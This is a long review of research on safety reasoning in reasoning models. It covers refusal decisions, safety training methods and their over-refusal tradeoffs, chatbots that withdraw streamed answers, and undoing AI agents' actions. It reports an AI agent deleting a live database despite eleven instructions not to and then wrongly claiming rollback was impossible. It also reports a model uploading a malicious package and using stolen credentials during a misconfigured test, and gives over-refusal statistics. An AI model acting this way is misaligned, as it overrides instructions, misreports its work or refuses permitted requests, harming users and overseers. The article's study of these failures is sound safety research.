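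Ri and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that later reasoning rarely changes the decision set by the opening. The formula supports this less directly than it seems to, because it measures whether answers from one prefix agree with each other and does not compare them with answers from a longer prefix. If all eight answers are refusals after 20% of the reasoning and all eight are compliant after the whole of it, both prefixes score zero, although the reasoning between them has reversed the decision. The formula also does not measure differences between chains. If four chains for a prompt lead firmly to refusal and four lead firmly to compliance, every prefix again scores zero, even though the opening of the reasoning has decided the outcome.

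A separate comparison is a better test of whether safety reflection changes the decision. The researchers sampled 32 answers per prompt with reasoning off and 32 with it on. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. For Qwen, Olmo and Phi, reasoning mostly moved decisions toward compliance, which improved results on harmless prompts but worsened them on harmful ones. GPT-OSS's decisions moved toward refusal. Forcing the models to keep reasoning past their natural stopping point changed little.

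Reasoning changed some decisions, up to 30% in the most affected case, but it did not improve both kinds of decision at once for any model.

### When the text changes its mind

The third experiment comes closest to testing safety reflection itself. The researchers sampled four chains of thought for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled every sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. All three models gave the same label to 64% of sentences, and each gave a different label to only 1.3%.

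Wherever a chain switched from one leaning to the other, the researchers cut it off before the switch and again after it, and sampled 100 final answers from each point. They then computed

$$\Delta = s\,(q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}})$$

where q is the refusal rate, and s is 1 for a turn toward refusal and −1 for a turn toward compliance. Suppose a model is planning the text message that tricks a neighbour out of her PIN, and then writes, "This looks like fraud." If 40 of 100 answers refuse before that sentence and 75 refuse after it, Δ is 0.35, so the sentence matters. If the count goes from 98 to 99, the model was going to refuse anyway.

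Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained at least one switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers from the earlier point already went the same way. Of the switches that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction the text implied.

That last figure is encouraging because it suggests that models can genuinely reflect, although they rarely do. Effective switches occurred about once in every five to eleven chains.

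The estimated share of idle switches is probably somewhat too high. With 100 answers on each side and a refusal rate near 50%, a shift has to reach about 14 percentage points to pass the usual 5% significance test, so many switches with smaller real effects would count as idle. The experiment also tests each switch separately. The reasoning may still have mattered if an earlier sentence settled the decision before the model appeared to waver.

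### Why a predictable answer can still depend on the reasoning

We would expect high predictability and low continuation variance from reasoning that has no effect on the answer, but also from reasoning that reliably leads to the same answer. For example, a model that works out 17 × 24 step by step will almost always reach 408. An observer can predict this in advance, and continuations from any point in the working will agree, yet the model might get the answer wrong without the working. Ri and colleagues caution that early predictability is not a failure in itself, because some prompts are clear enough to decide at once.

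A signal that can be read from the hidden state need not cause the decision. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a model's reasoning, removed everything after it and let the model continue. Their tasks were mathematics, general knowledge and logic puzzles, not safety. A probe could predict from the hidden states whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it, but pushing the hidden states along a single direction taken from the probe did not change the behaviour. Pushing along eight directions at once changed about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error, and left most of the others unchanged.

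They also found that reasoning matters more on harder tasks. Gemma 2 9B followed the planted error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on difficult reasoning problems. Reasoning may likewise have little effect on safety decisions about obvious requests and more on decisions about ambiguous ones. Ri and colleagues could check this by repeating their second and third experiments on only the prompts where the first-token probe's prediction is uncertain.

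Changing the reasoning is a better test than predicting its result, and such changes often alter the answer. Peng and colleagues moved safety scores by about 20 points in either direction with 200 words of another model's reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues restored safe behaviour with a short reminder in the first few steps. Together with the Princeton results, this suggests that the opening of the reasoning substantially affects the answer and that models seldom reverse themselves afterwards. The first-token probe shows that the opening is itself largely predictable without intervention.

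### Retesting the defences

Ri and colleagues then applied nine safety methods to all four models. Four of the methods are new here:

- SafeRemind, from Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, inserts a safety reminder when the model's uncertainty about its next token suddenly drops.
- ThinkSafe fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning, after a classifier has removed the unsafe examples.
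- RAPO uses reinforcement learning to match the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request.
- STAIR combines structured safety reasoning with several rounds of preference training.

The table shows results for the model that complied most with harmful prompts and the one that complied least.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, harmful prompts answered | Qwen3-8B, harmless prompts refused | GPT-OSS-20B, harmful prompts answered | GPT-OSS-20B, harmless prompts refused |
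|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| Progressive Self-Reflection | 86.9% | 6.1% | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 49.2% |
| SAFEPATH, primer inserted | 68.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
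| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

None of the 36 combinations of method and model reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. SafeKey cut harmful compliance on Qwen from 86.9% to 56.3% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 28.0%. On GPT-OSS, it raised harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.0% and cut over-refusal from 44.9% to 19.4%. R1-ACT and RAPO made GPT-OSS worse on both measures. A likely reason is that GPT-OSS began with much stronger safety training, which was weakened by fine-tuning on reasoning from other sources.

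On Phi, all three methods that intervene at run time left the model refusing harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. SafeRemind, for example, reduced harmful compliance from 47.3% to 33.3% but raised over-refusal from 38.5% to 70.4%. This counts against the claim by Kim and colleagues that reminder phrases in the reasoning play a pivotal role in safety, at least if safety includes telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

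Ri and colleagues say the methods mostly reduce one error by increasing the other. That description is a little harsh for Qwen. The untreated model refused 13.1% of harmful prompts and 6.0% of harmless ones, a gap of about 7 points. After RAPO, it refused 65.3% and 35.0%, a gap of about 30 points. Some of this increase may occur simply because the untreated model answered nearly everything, which left no room for a large gap. Still, an operator who cared mainly about harmful requests could reasonably prefer the RAPO version. On GPT-OSS, no method widened the gap by more than one point.

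The methods did not make models reflect more effectively either. The run-time methods made chains of thought switch stance less often, and usually made effective switches rarer too, by as much as 93% on Phi. Training on a model's own reasoning also reduced effective switches, while training on reasoning from other sources left their number about the same. Fewer switches are not necessarily a bad sign, because a model that starts out cautious has less to reverse. But they do mean that when these methods work, they do so by changing how the reasoning starts.

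Some of the retests differ from the originals. The researchers tested SAFEPATH only by inserting its primer, not by training the models. Their version of Progressive Self-Reflection checked only the reasoning, used a different question and allowed at most four rounds of checking per prompt. Its results on Qwen barely differ from the untreated model's, so the checks probably almost never flagged anything. For R1-ACT, the researchers describe a training set of only harmful requests, whereas In and colleagues had added 100 harmless examples to limit over-refusal. The researchers also kept each method's training settings fixed across the four models, whereas a developer adapting SafeKey to GPT-OSS would presumably have noticed the damage and adjusted the settings.

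All four models are open and of moderate size, and the tests cover single requests, not long conversations. The researchers also did not test the reset token, RLBF or RECAP, which train models more directly to reverse course. Running the stance-switch experiment on a RECAP model would show whether its frequent self-reflection changes the answers.

### Deciding before the reasoning starts

If models settle on a decision early, a developer could try to improve that decision. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* takes this approach with a method called PreSafe. The paper appeared in March 2026, three months before the Princeton study.

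The idea came from the results of switching reasoning off. R1-7B complied with 79.6% of WildJailbreak requests with reasoning and 24.8% without it. The effect was much larger than Ri and colleagues found in their models, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning only rationalises a fixed decision. But switching reasoning off also cut R1-7B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test from 50.0% to 19.3%.

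PreSafe therefore tries to keep the reasoning and copy only the decision. R1-7B with reasoning off and a larger DeepSeek model first answer a set of requests, and a small classifier learns to predict which ones they refuse. The classifier then gives each training request j a refusal probability p′ⱼ. A linear layer attached to the model being trained makes its own prediction pⱼ from the hidden states for the request, averaged over all its tokens. Training minimises

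$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \frac{0.5}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[p'_j \log p_j + (1-p'_j)\log(1-p_j)\big]$$

where M is the number of requests. The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests at once, without reasoning, and to reason as usual about harmless ones. The second changes the model's hidden states so that they carry the decision before any reasoning exists. SafeKey's added classifiers work similarly, but they read the hidden states after the model has restated the request. The linear layer is no longer needed after training.

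On R1-7B, compliance with WildJailbreak requests fell from 64.4% to 18.8%, as scored by a different judge from the one in the on-off comparison. Without the second term it fell only to 53.6%, so most of the improvement comes from training the hidden states. The AIME score fell from 50.0% to 46.0%. In the same comparison, R2D left WildJailbreak compliance at 65.0% and cut the AIME score to 30.7%.

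Over-refusal is harder to judge. The six PreSafe models refused 7.0% to 13.8% of 500 prompts from Alpaca. These are ordinary instructions, much easier than the harmless prompts in the Princeton study, so refusing a tenth of them would be a serious fault. However, Qwen3-4B scored 16.8% on the same test before PreSafe training, which is implausibly high, so the count may include answers that are not refusals.

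PreSafe is a prevention method, as defined earlier, and it shares the weakness of prevention. Its training does not teach the model to reconsider after wrongly judging a request harmless. Its tests do not include prefilled reasoning, which would skip the point where the model learned to decide. The protection also weakens when sampling is more random. Compliance with WildJailbreak prompts rises steeply once the temperature, which controls randomness, goes above 0.8.

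In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) start from a similar diagnosis but take the opposite approach. They gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to four open models. Most of the reasoning stayed safe, and when it became harmful, the answer tended to become harmful too. They say safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made.

Their method, SEAR, rewards the model for exploring a harmful line of reasoning and then giving a safe answer. RECAP inserts the harmful reasoning, while SEAR trains the model to write it. For a harmful prompt, with M(·) as the highest score that a moderation classifier gives a text in any category of harm, the rewards for the reasoning z and the answer y are

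$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min\big(M(z),\, 0.3\big) \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - M(y)$$

The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive to make the reasoning more harmful than that. In a first version, which gave every token the sum of the two rewards, the reasoning kept growing more harmful and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts. Giving each part of the output its own reward fixed this. Kim and Kumar report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model balances safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size and is better at resisting prefilled reasoning. But its chains of thought would be unsuitable for display. In one sample, the model works through how to obtain explicit images and use them for blackmail before it refuses.

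## Chatbots that withdraw answers already on the screen

A chatbot can hide SEAR's harmful reasoning from the user, but most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. If an answer becomes harmful partway through, the user may see it disappear.

In January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, it deleted some answers after displaying them. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) reports that when asked about Tiananmen Square, the chatbot typed out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." When asked about the Uyghurs, it wrote paragraphs on human rights violations, then replaced them with the same message.

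Microsoft's Bing chatbot had done something similar in February 2023, during a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that left him "deeply unsettled", according to Mollman (2023). Roose asked the chatbot to imagine fulfilling its darkest wishes. The press report *I want to destroy whatever I want* describes how it began listing destructive acts, such as hacking into computers, before an apology replaced the list.

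### Three causes that look alike

A user can't tell from the screen why an answer vanished. The operator's classifier may have flagged the text, or the interface may have applied a rule, such as a ban on certain words. The model could also have written a reset token after the server had displayed its draft.

Meyer ran an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 on a laptop, outside DeepSeek's online service, and it answered the questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. This suggests that the online service adds a filter, but the small version is a different model trained to imitate R1, so its training could also explain the difference.

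Network traffic is better evidence. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) asked five Chinese chatbots 80 politically sensitive questions in March 2025. They posed each one in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times per service. They also decrypted the data sent between the server and the browser and compared it with what the user saw.

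| Service | What happens to the answer | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi | It stops, and an error message replaces any visible text | Documented: the server sends an explicit content-filter signal |
| Baidu-Chat | The browser receives all of it but displays only part, sometimes a word or two | Documented that the cut happens in the browser; what triggers it is inferred |
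| Doubao | Most of it appears, then a refusal sentence arrives as ordinary text | Inferred from a notice, sent separately, suggesting a change of subject |
| Bing (2023) | An apology replaces it | Inferred |

The signal identifies a filter but not its type, which could be a trained classifier or a list of words. Ablove and colleagues also ran their tests on DeepSeek's V3 model rather than R1, about six weeks after Meyer's report. A filter therefore probably caused what Meyer saw, but the traffic does not prove it.

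A filter is also more likely than a trained reversal in Bing's case, because Zhang and colleagues did not publish the reset token until September 2024. None of these cases is evidence that a model withdrew its own answer.

### Holding text back or showing it at once

An operator can avoid visible withdrawals by checking text before displaying it. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, does this by default, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. The service collects text in a buffer, runs its filters and releases the text in chunks if it passes. Operators can instead choose the Asynchronous Filter, which sends each token immediately and runs the filters at the same time.

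The following figures are invented to illustrate the choice. Suppose the model writes r = 50 tokens a second, the filter checks the text every n = 100 tokens, and each check takes d = 0.4 seconds. A harmful passage that starts just after one check will have 100 tokens on the screen when the next check begins. The model writes another 20 before the result arrives, so the number of harmful tokens visible before removal can reach

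$$n + rd = 100 + 50 \times 0.4 = 120$$

With buffering, the user sees none of these tokens if the check catches them. But even for a harmless answer, the first words take

$$\frac{n}{r} + d = \frac{100}{50} + 0.4 = 2.4 \text{ seconds}$$

to appear, and the rest arrives in blocks. Checking every 20 tokens would reduce the exposure to 40 tokens and the wait to 0.8 seconds. It would also require five times as many checks, with less new text to go on at each one.

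Microsoft guarantees a signal from the asynchronous filter within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, or five seconds of output at the speed assumed above. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter flags a 991-character passage that the service has already sent.

The filter then stops the stream, but the text already displayed stays on the screen unless the application removes it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* advises developers to write code that does this. Microsoft recommends buffering for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and immediate display for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. It also warns that its promise to protect customers against copyright claims may not cover material that the filter flags late.

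Many developers evidently care about speed. AI SDK's troubleshooting guide *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* passes on users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter when text arrives slowly and "in big chunks". In the forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a developer who made the switch reported replies at "lightning speed". Microsoft restricted the option to approved customers in 2024 but has since opened it to everyone.

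Starting with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's classifiers can also stop an answer partway through streaming, with the stop reason "refusal". In the September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer received the partial text without a refusal message and had to write one for the user. By June 2026, Anthropic was supplying a category and an explanation for the refusal, along with instructions for retrying the request on another model. The developer's application still determines what the user sees afterwards.

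A stop does not always mean the request was unacceptable. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* suggested that developers who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 try Sonnet 4, because it had different usage restrictions.

### What removal cannot undo

Readers can remember or record text before a chatbot deletes it. In the illustration above, the first harmful token stays visible for up to 2.4 seconds, enough time to read about ten words at four words a second. A casual reader would miss most of the passage, but a screen recording would capture all of it. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a Reddit user's screen recording of an answer that DeepSeek's app then removed.

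The text may also remain on the user's machine. Ablove and colleagues found that the blocked answers DeepSeek and Qwen sent to the browser were, on average, almost as long as complete ones. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen sent the browser a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. If a service searched the web first, the links it found also reached the browser.

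A program that receives answers through an API, the interface for software, may have no screen to clear. It may also have saved the text, emailed it or passed it to another model before the filter's signal arrives.

How much a late intervention helps depends on the harm. An insult does its damage as soon as the user reads it. With long instructions, stopping early keeps the later steps from the user, even if the first lines stay visible. Most of the protection then comes from stopping the answer rather than deleting the text already shown. DeepSeek and Qwen often stopped too late to withhold the later steps.

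### Withdrawal as political censorship

The answers these Chinese services withdrew were politically sensitive, not dangerous in the sense most safety researchers mean. Some were trivial. NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot greeted a user's "Taiwanese friend" with a "Nǐ hǎo" and some emojis, then replaced the greeting with its stock refusal.

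Chinese law gives operators a strong reason to filter. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), describes 2023 rules that ban AI-generated content liable to incite subversion, threaten national security or harm the country's image. In July 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered two AI services to close for failing to meet legal requirements. Ablove and colleagues argue that safety training is too unreliable to satisfy such rules by itself, so operators add external filters. That explanation is plausible, but the operators have not confirmed it. DeepSeek and Baidu did not answer RSF's questions about their moderation policies.

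Operators probably choose speed, as Azure's customers do, when they show text before they have finished checking it. Legal compliance is not the reason, since buffering the text would satisfy the censors better.

Users can't easily predict what will be blocked. At the input stage, four of the five services blocked the same questions in all five runs. Blocking was much less consistent once an answer had begun. Of the 349 questions blocked at that point, only 29 were blocked in every run. (There were only 240 questions, so the total must count a question once for each service that blocked it.) The model words its answer differently on each run, and the filter reacts to that wording. A user who asks again may therefore get an answer, with no explanation of what changed.

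DeepSeek's filter withdrew 73.5% of answers that followed a completed web search but only 11.7% of those written without one. The search results may have introduced forbidden material into the answers. But DeepSeek's system controlled when searches ran, so it may instead have searched more often on sensitive questions.

A user who sees a stock message like DeepSeek's cannot tell whether the vanished answer was false, dangerous or merely forbidden. Visibly withdrawing an answer is clumsier than training a model to avoid the subject, but it is more honest in one respect, because the user can see that the system produced an answer and so has more reason to suspect censorship.

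### Repairing an answer before the user notices

A system can also hold back a few words and fix the answer before displaying them. RLBF's output handler keeps a small buffer for this purpose. *Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Self-Sanitize*, a method that does the same without retraining the model.

A small classifier reads the model's hidden state at each token j and estimates the probability pⱼ that the answer is harmful. The system raises an alarm at token i if the average over the last k tokens exceeds a threshold τ:

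$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=i-k+1}^{i} p_j > \tau$$

Averaging prevents one odd token from triggering an alarm, but it also delays the alarm. To compensate, the system withholds the newest m tokens from the user. When the alarm goes off, the system discards those tokens, inserts a repair instruction suited to the type of harm and has the model continue from the text already on the screen. The user sees a short pause. Unlike a reset or an RLBF correction, the repair removes the discarded text from the model's context. But any harmful text before those m tokens stays in the answer.

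Fu and colleagues tested the method only on leaks of private information, using four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives average leakage scores, where lower is better. Self-Defend, an existing defence, uses a second copy of the model to review requests.

| Test | No defence | Self-Defend | Self-Sanitize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing private examples in the prompt | 48.3 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
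| Inferring personal details from a user's comments | 45.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Repeating an earlier conversation | 28.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Self-Sanitize more clearly outperforms Self-Defend on usefulness. On harmless questions that require the examples in the prompt, the average score was 43.4 without a defence, 42.0 with Self-Sanitize and 18.4 with Self-Defend. Fu and colleagues report that Self-Sanitize adds 2% to generation overhead and 8% to latency.

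The results provide less evidence about repair in the middle of an answer. For most of the models, the classifier raised the alarm within ten tokens on average. That count seems to begin at the start of the answer, because Fu and colleagues attribute Llama 2's slower alarms to its wordy openings. If so, the classifier was mostly recognising a malicious request early, and the system had little text to repair.

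*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's internal activity as it writes, rather than taking text back. It matches the hidden state at each token to one of 800 learned patterns. If that pattern is more common in harmful responses than in safe ones, it shifts the hidden state toward a similar pattern associated with safe responses, which affects the next token.

On prompts from the WildGuard dataset that had originally produced harmful responses, this method reduced Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 87.3% to 30.6%. The refusal rate on prompts that had originally received safe responses barely changed, from 24.8% to 25.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell only from 85.4% to 59.2%, no better than with a safety reminder in the prompt. The edits can also damage the writing. In three of the six combinations of model and dataset, the chosen setting failed to meet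 one of the researchers' four limits on text quality.

TRACE also includes a detector for operators who prefer to stop a harmful answer. It estimates a risk qᵢ at each token and combines the estimates into a running total:

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

The detector flags the answer when R passes 0.5. On WildGuard responses from the InternLM3 model, it caught 87.0% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 8.1% of safe ones. Its median first detection came 17% of the way through the response, about 100 tokens into a 600-token answer. An operator who displayed text as it was generated would therefore often show a good deal of an answer before the detector flagged it.

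Because R can never fall, small risks add up over a long answer. A constant risk of 0.1% per token would push R past the threshold after 693 tokens, even if nothing harmful appeared. On the second dataset, S-Eval, most of the detector's false alarms did come from the longest fifth of responses, so the harmless answers most likely to be withdrawn are the long ones, which users have spent the most time reading.

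## AI agents whose actions cannot be undone

A chatbot's operator can at least partly withdraw a harmful answer, because the answer is text on machines the operator controls. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, and the software around it carries out some of what it writes. A line of its text may send an email, make a payment or delete a database, and removing the line afterwards does not undo the action.

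Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, describe an agent's state at time t as a pair:

$$(E_t, W_t)$$

The software can always cut the information in the model's context (E) back to an earlier point, but it can restore the state of the outside world (W) only in part. Resets, backtracking and safety reflection all operate on E.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the model. Zhai and colleagues sort the rest into three classes:

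- A reversible action has an exact inverse. An agent that has created a file can delete it.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable result. An agent that has booked a ticket can cancel it and lose the fee.
- An irreversible action has neither. Examples are a payment that has settled and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

In symbols, an action a is reversible if there is another action a⁻¹ such that

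$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$$

where "exec" means carrying out the action and "id" leaves the world as it was.

Researchers disagree about how to classify sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, count any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Both can be right, because a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked medical record. The class depends on what the email contains, so the tool's name alone is not enough to determine it.

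Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have permission to write it back, and nobody outside may have seen the change or acted on it. They drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 irreversible. These ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, he agreed with the draft on 75 and rated 67 harder to undo than the draft had.

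### One harmful action out of ten

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to prepare a sale, which will take ten actions. Just after the third action, the software saves a copy of the shop's files and database. The fourth action sends the customer list, with home addresses, to the wrong company. The model notices the mistake as it finishes the sixth.

| Action | After a reset | After a rollback to the saved copy |
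|---|---|---|
| 1–3: reads sales figures, drafts a poster, lowers prices | Poster and new prices remain | Poster and new prices remain |
| 4: emails the customer list to the wrong company | The company still has the list | The company still has the list |
| 5: deletes old orders from the database | Orders are still missing | Orders return |
| 6: books a newspaper advert | Booking stands | Booking stands |

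A reset discards what the model wrote during the six steps, but the email stays in the company's inbox. This may make matters worse, because a user who sees only what follows the reset won't see the record of the email. If the software also clears the model's context, the model may send the list again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, lists such duplicate effects among the known failures.

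The rollback recovers the orders because the database was part of the saved state. The agent can compensate for the advert by cancelling it, perhaps for a fee. It can ask the company to delete the list, but it cannot make the staff forget what they have read. Recognising the mistake at the sixth action is still useful, because the agent can stop before taking the remaining four.

Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for where to restart. The agent returns to the point just before its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, which here is the point after action 3. They prove that this point minimises

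$$C_{\text{compensation}} + C_{\text{wasted work}}$$

among all the points to which the agent could acceptably return. But their procedure then reverses everything after that point, including the harmless newspaper booking. Undoing only the actions that caused a problem could cost less.

In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the rule gave results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The conflicts came from simulated users who changed their instructions midway, and the simulated tools were already labelled by class, so the test does not show whether a model would notice its own harmful actions.

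### Designs for undoing an agent's actions

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early proposal to let agents act first and check afterwards. They argued that people can judge an action more easily from its result than from the code that will perform it. Zhang, Chi and colleagues made a similar argument for letting a model start an answer before judging it. A model can discard a harmful draft, but an agent may have to cause the harm before anyone can judge the result. Patil and colleagues accept that checking first is sometimes better. They would rather taste a cake than check its recipe, but they might prefer to check the process behind an audit report.

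For each action, GoEX looks up a known reverse command or asks a language model to write one, and records whether it worked. Its designers accept that the model may get each new reversal wrong once. A failed reversal is tolerable for a chat message but not for a large bank transfer. For databases, GoEX can instead leave a change provisional until the user approves it, which guarantees that the user can reverse it but slows the system. For actions with no undo, it limits the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

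Later designs borrow the database transaction, a group of steps that either takes effect as a whole or leaves no trace. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as a transaction, which is rolled back or compensated for if it fails its checks. *POLAR* (2026) describes two other systems. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and, after a failure, runs these actions in reverse order. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that lists completed actions and reverses them depending on a measure of severity. POLAR's own contribution is to work out the recovery path before the agent acts, so that someone can inspect the path in time.

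DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, released two systems, StateFork and Waypoint, that can save and restore an agent's whole computing environment. This would include programs and settings as well as database tables, but restoring them would not unsend an email.

*Atomix* (2026) and *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) therefore hold back irreversible effects until the system has checked the work that led to them. In the shop example, the email would wait in a queue, and the agent could cancel it at the sixth action. This is equivalent to buffering a chatbot's text. Chen reports fewer failures involving irreversible effects, with "modest approval and latency overhead". Holding effects back is not always possible, because an agent that needs a reply to an email has to send the email first.

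Compensation can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate operation with its own permissions and errors. The agent may not know whether it has anything to compensate for. An error message after a payment attempt does not prove the payment failed, so an agent that tries again may pay twice.

Even a successful undo can destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, after which a second person edited it too. They then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit, which erased the second person's work in all eight tests. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. Where both had changed the same line, the software left the decision to a person. In a similar database test, deleting a table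 that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check that compared only those two states would have missed the loss.

*Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of some kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### Two incidents

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database while building an app for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The users had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent stopped itself.

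The agent then claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that the user, Lemkin, recovered the data manually. He could do so because a usable copy existed, though the agent's error nearly led the users to give up. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A model that chooses its next step based on whether it can undo the last one needs accurate information about the system, which better reflection cannot supply.

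Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, adding a mode in which the agent can only plan, and giving the agent access to the documentation. The separation is probably the most important change, since it does not depend on the agent's judgement. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint saves the project's files, the conversation with the agent and the database, but a rollback still restores the database only if the user selects it. Restoring a live database takes a separate procedure.

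Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the second incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, during a security test. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and the connection was live. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter more of the company's infrastructure.

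PyPI's security systems removed the package, which prevented further installations but could not undo the 15 that had already happened. The security company can compensate for the disclosure by replacing its credentials, but cannot undo it.

Early in its reasoning, before it acted, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, and did not reconsider. In chains of thought about harmful requests, Ri and colleagues found many similar turns towards refusal that did not change the decision.

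Two other models reached real systems during tests. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but did not stop for that reason in any of them. An internal research model did stop when it concluded that its target was real, which limited the damage to the company concerned, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees a possible sign of progress in the newest model's behaviour, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

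### Reflecting before the action

A model that can recognise a problem should do so before it takes an irreversible action. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes a test in which a user's request to cancel something matched more than one record. In 63% of the runs where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after it had made the cancellation. In those runs, the model had the information it needed to ask the user a question before cancelling.

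Whether a check is worth making depends on how much a later repair could recover. Let q be the chance that an action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, d the chance that a check would catch it, and r the share of the harm that a later repair would undo. If a check costs c, it is worth making when

$$q\,d\,(1-r)\,H > c$$

In an invented example, an action has a 1% chance of causing £1,000 of harm, and a check that costs £1 catches 80% of mistakes. If the harm can't be undone, the check saves £8 on average, so it is worthwhile. If a rollback would recover 95% of the loss, the check saves only 40p on average, which is less than it costs. In the Mythos 5 incident, the check had no chance of catching the mistake, because the model checked its plan against a false belief about where it was.

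A model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation may not refuse them when it uses tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that they refused harmful requests less often when they had tools. One suggested cause is that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request before the final response partly corrected the problem.

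Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained models on tool use directly. In their method, MOSAIC, the model plans a step and may then write a safety check, which covers whether the action is irreversible. It then acts, refuses or asks the user. For each task the model makes four attempts, and another language model compares them in pairs. Attempt i receives the reward

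$$R_i = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i, j)$$

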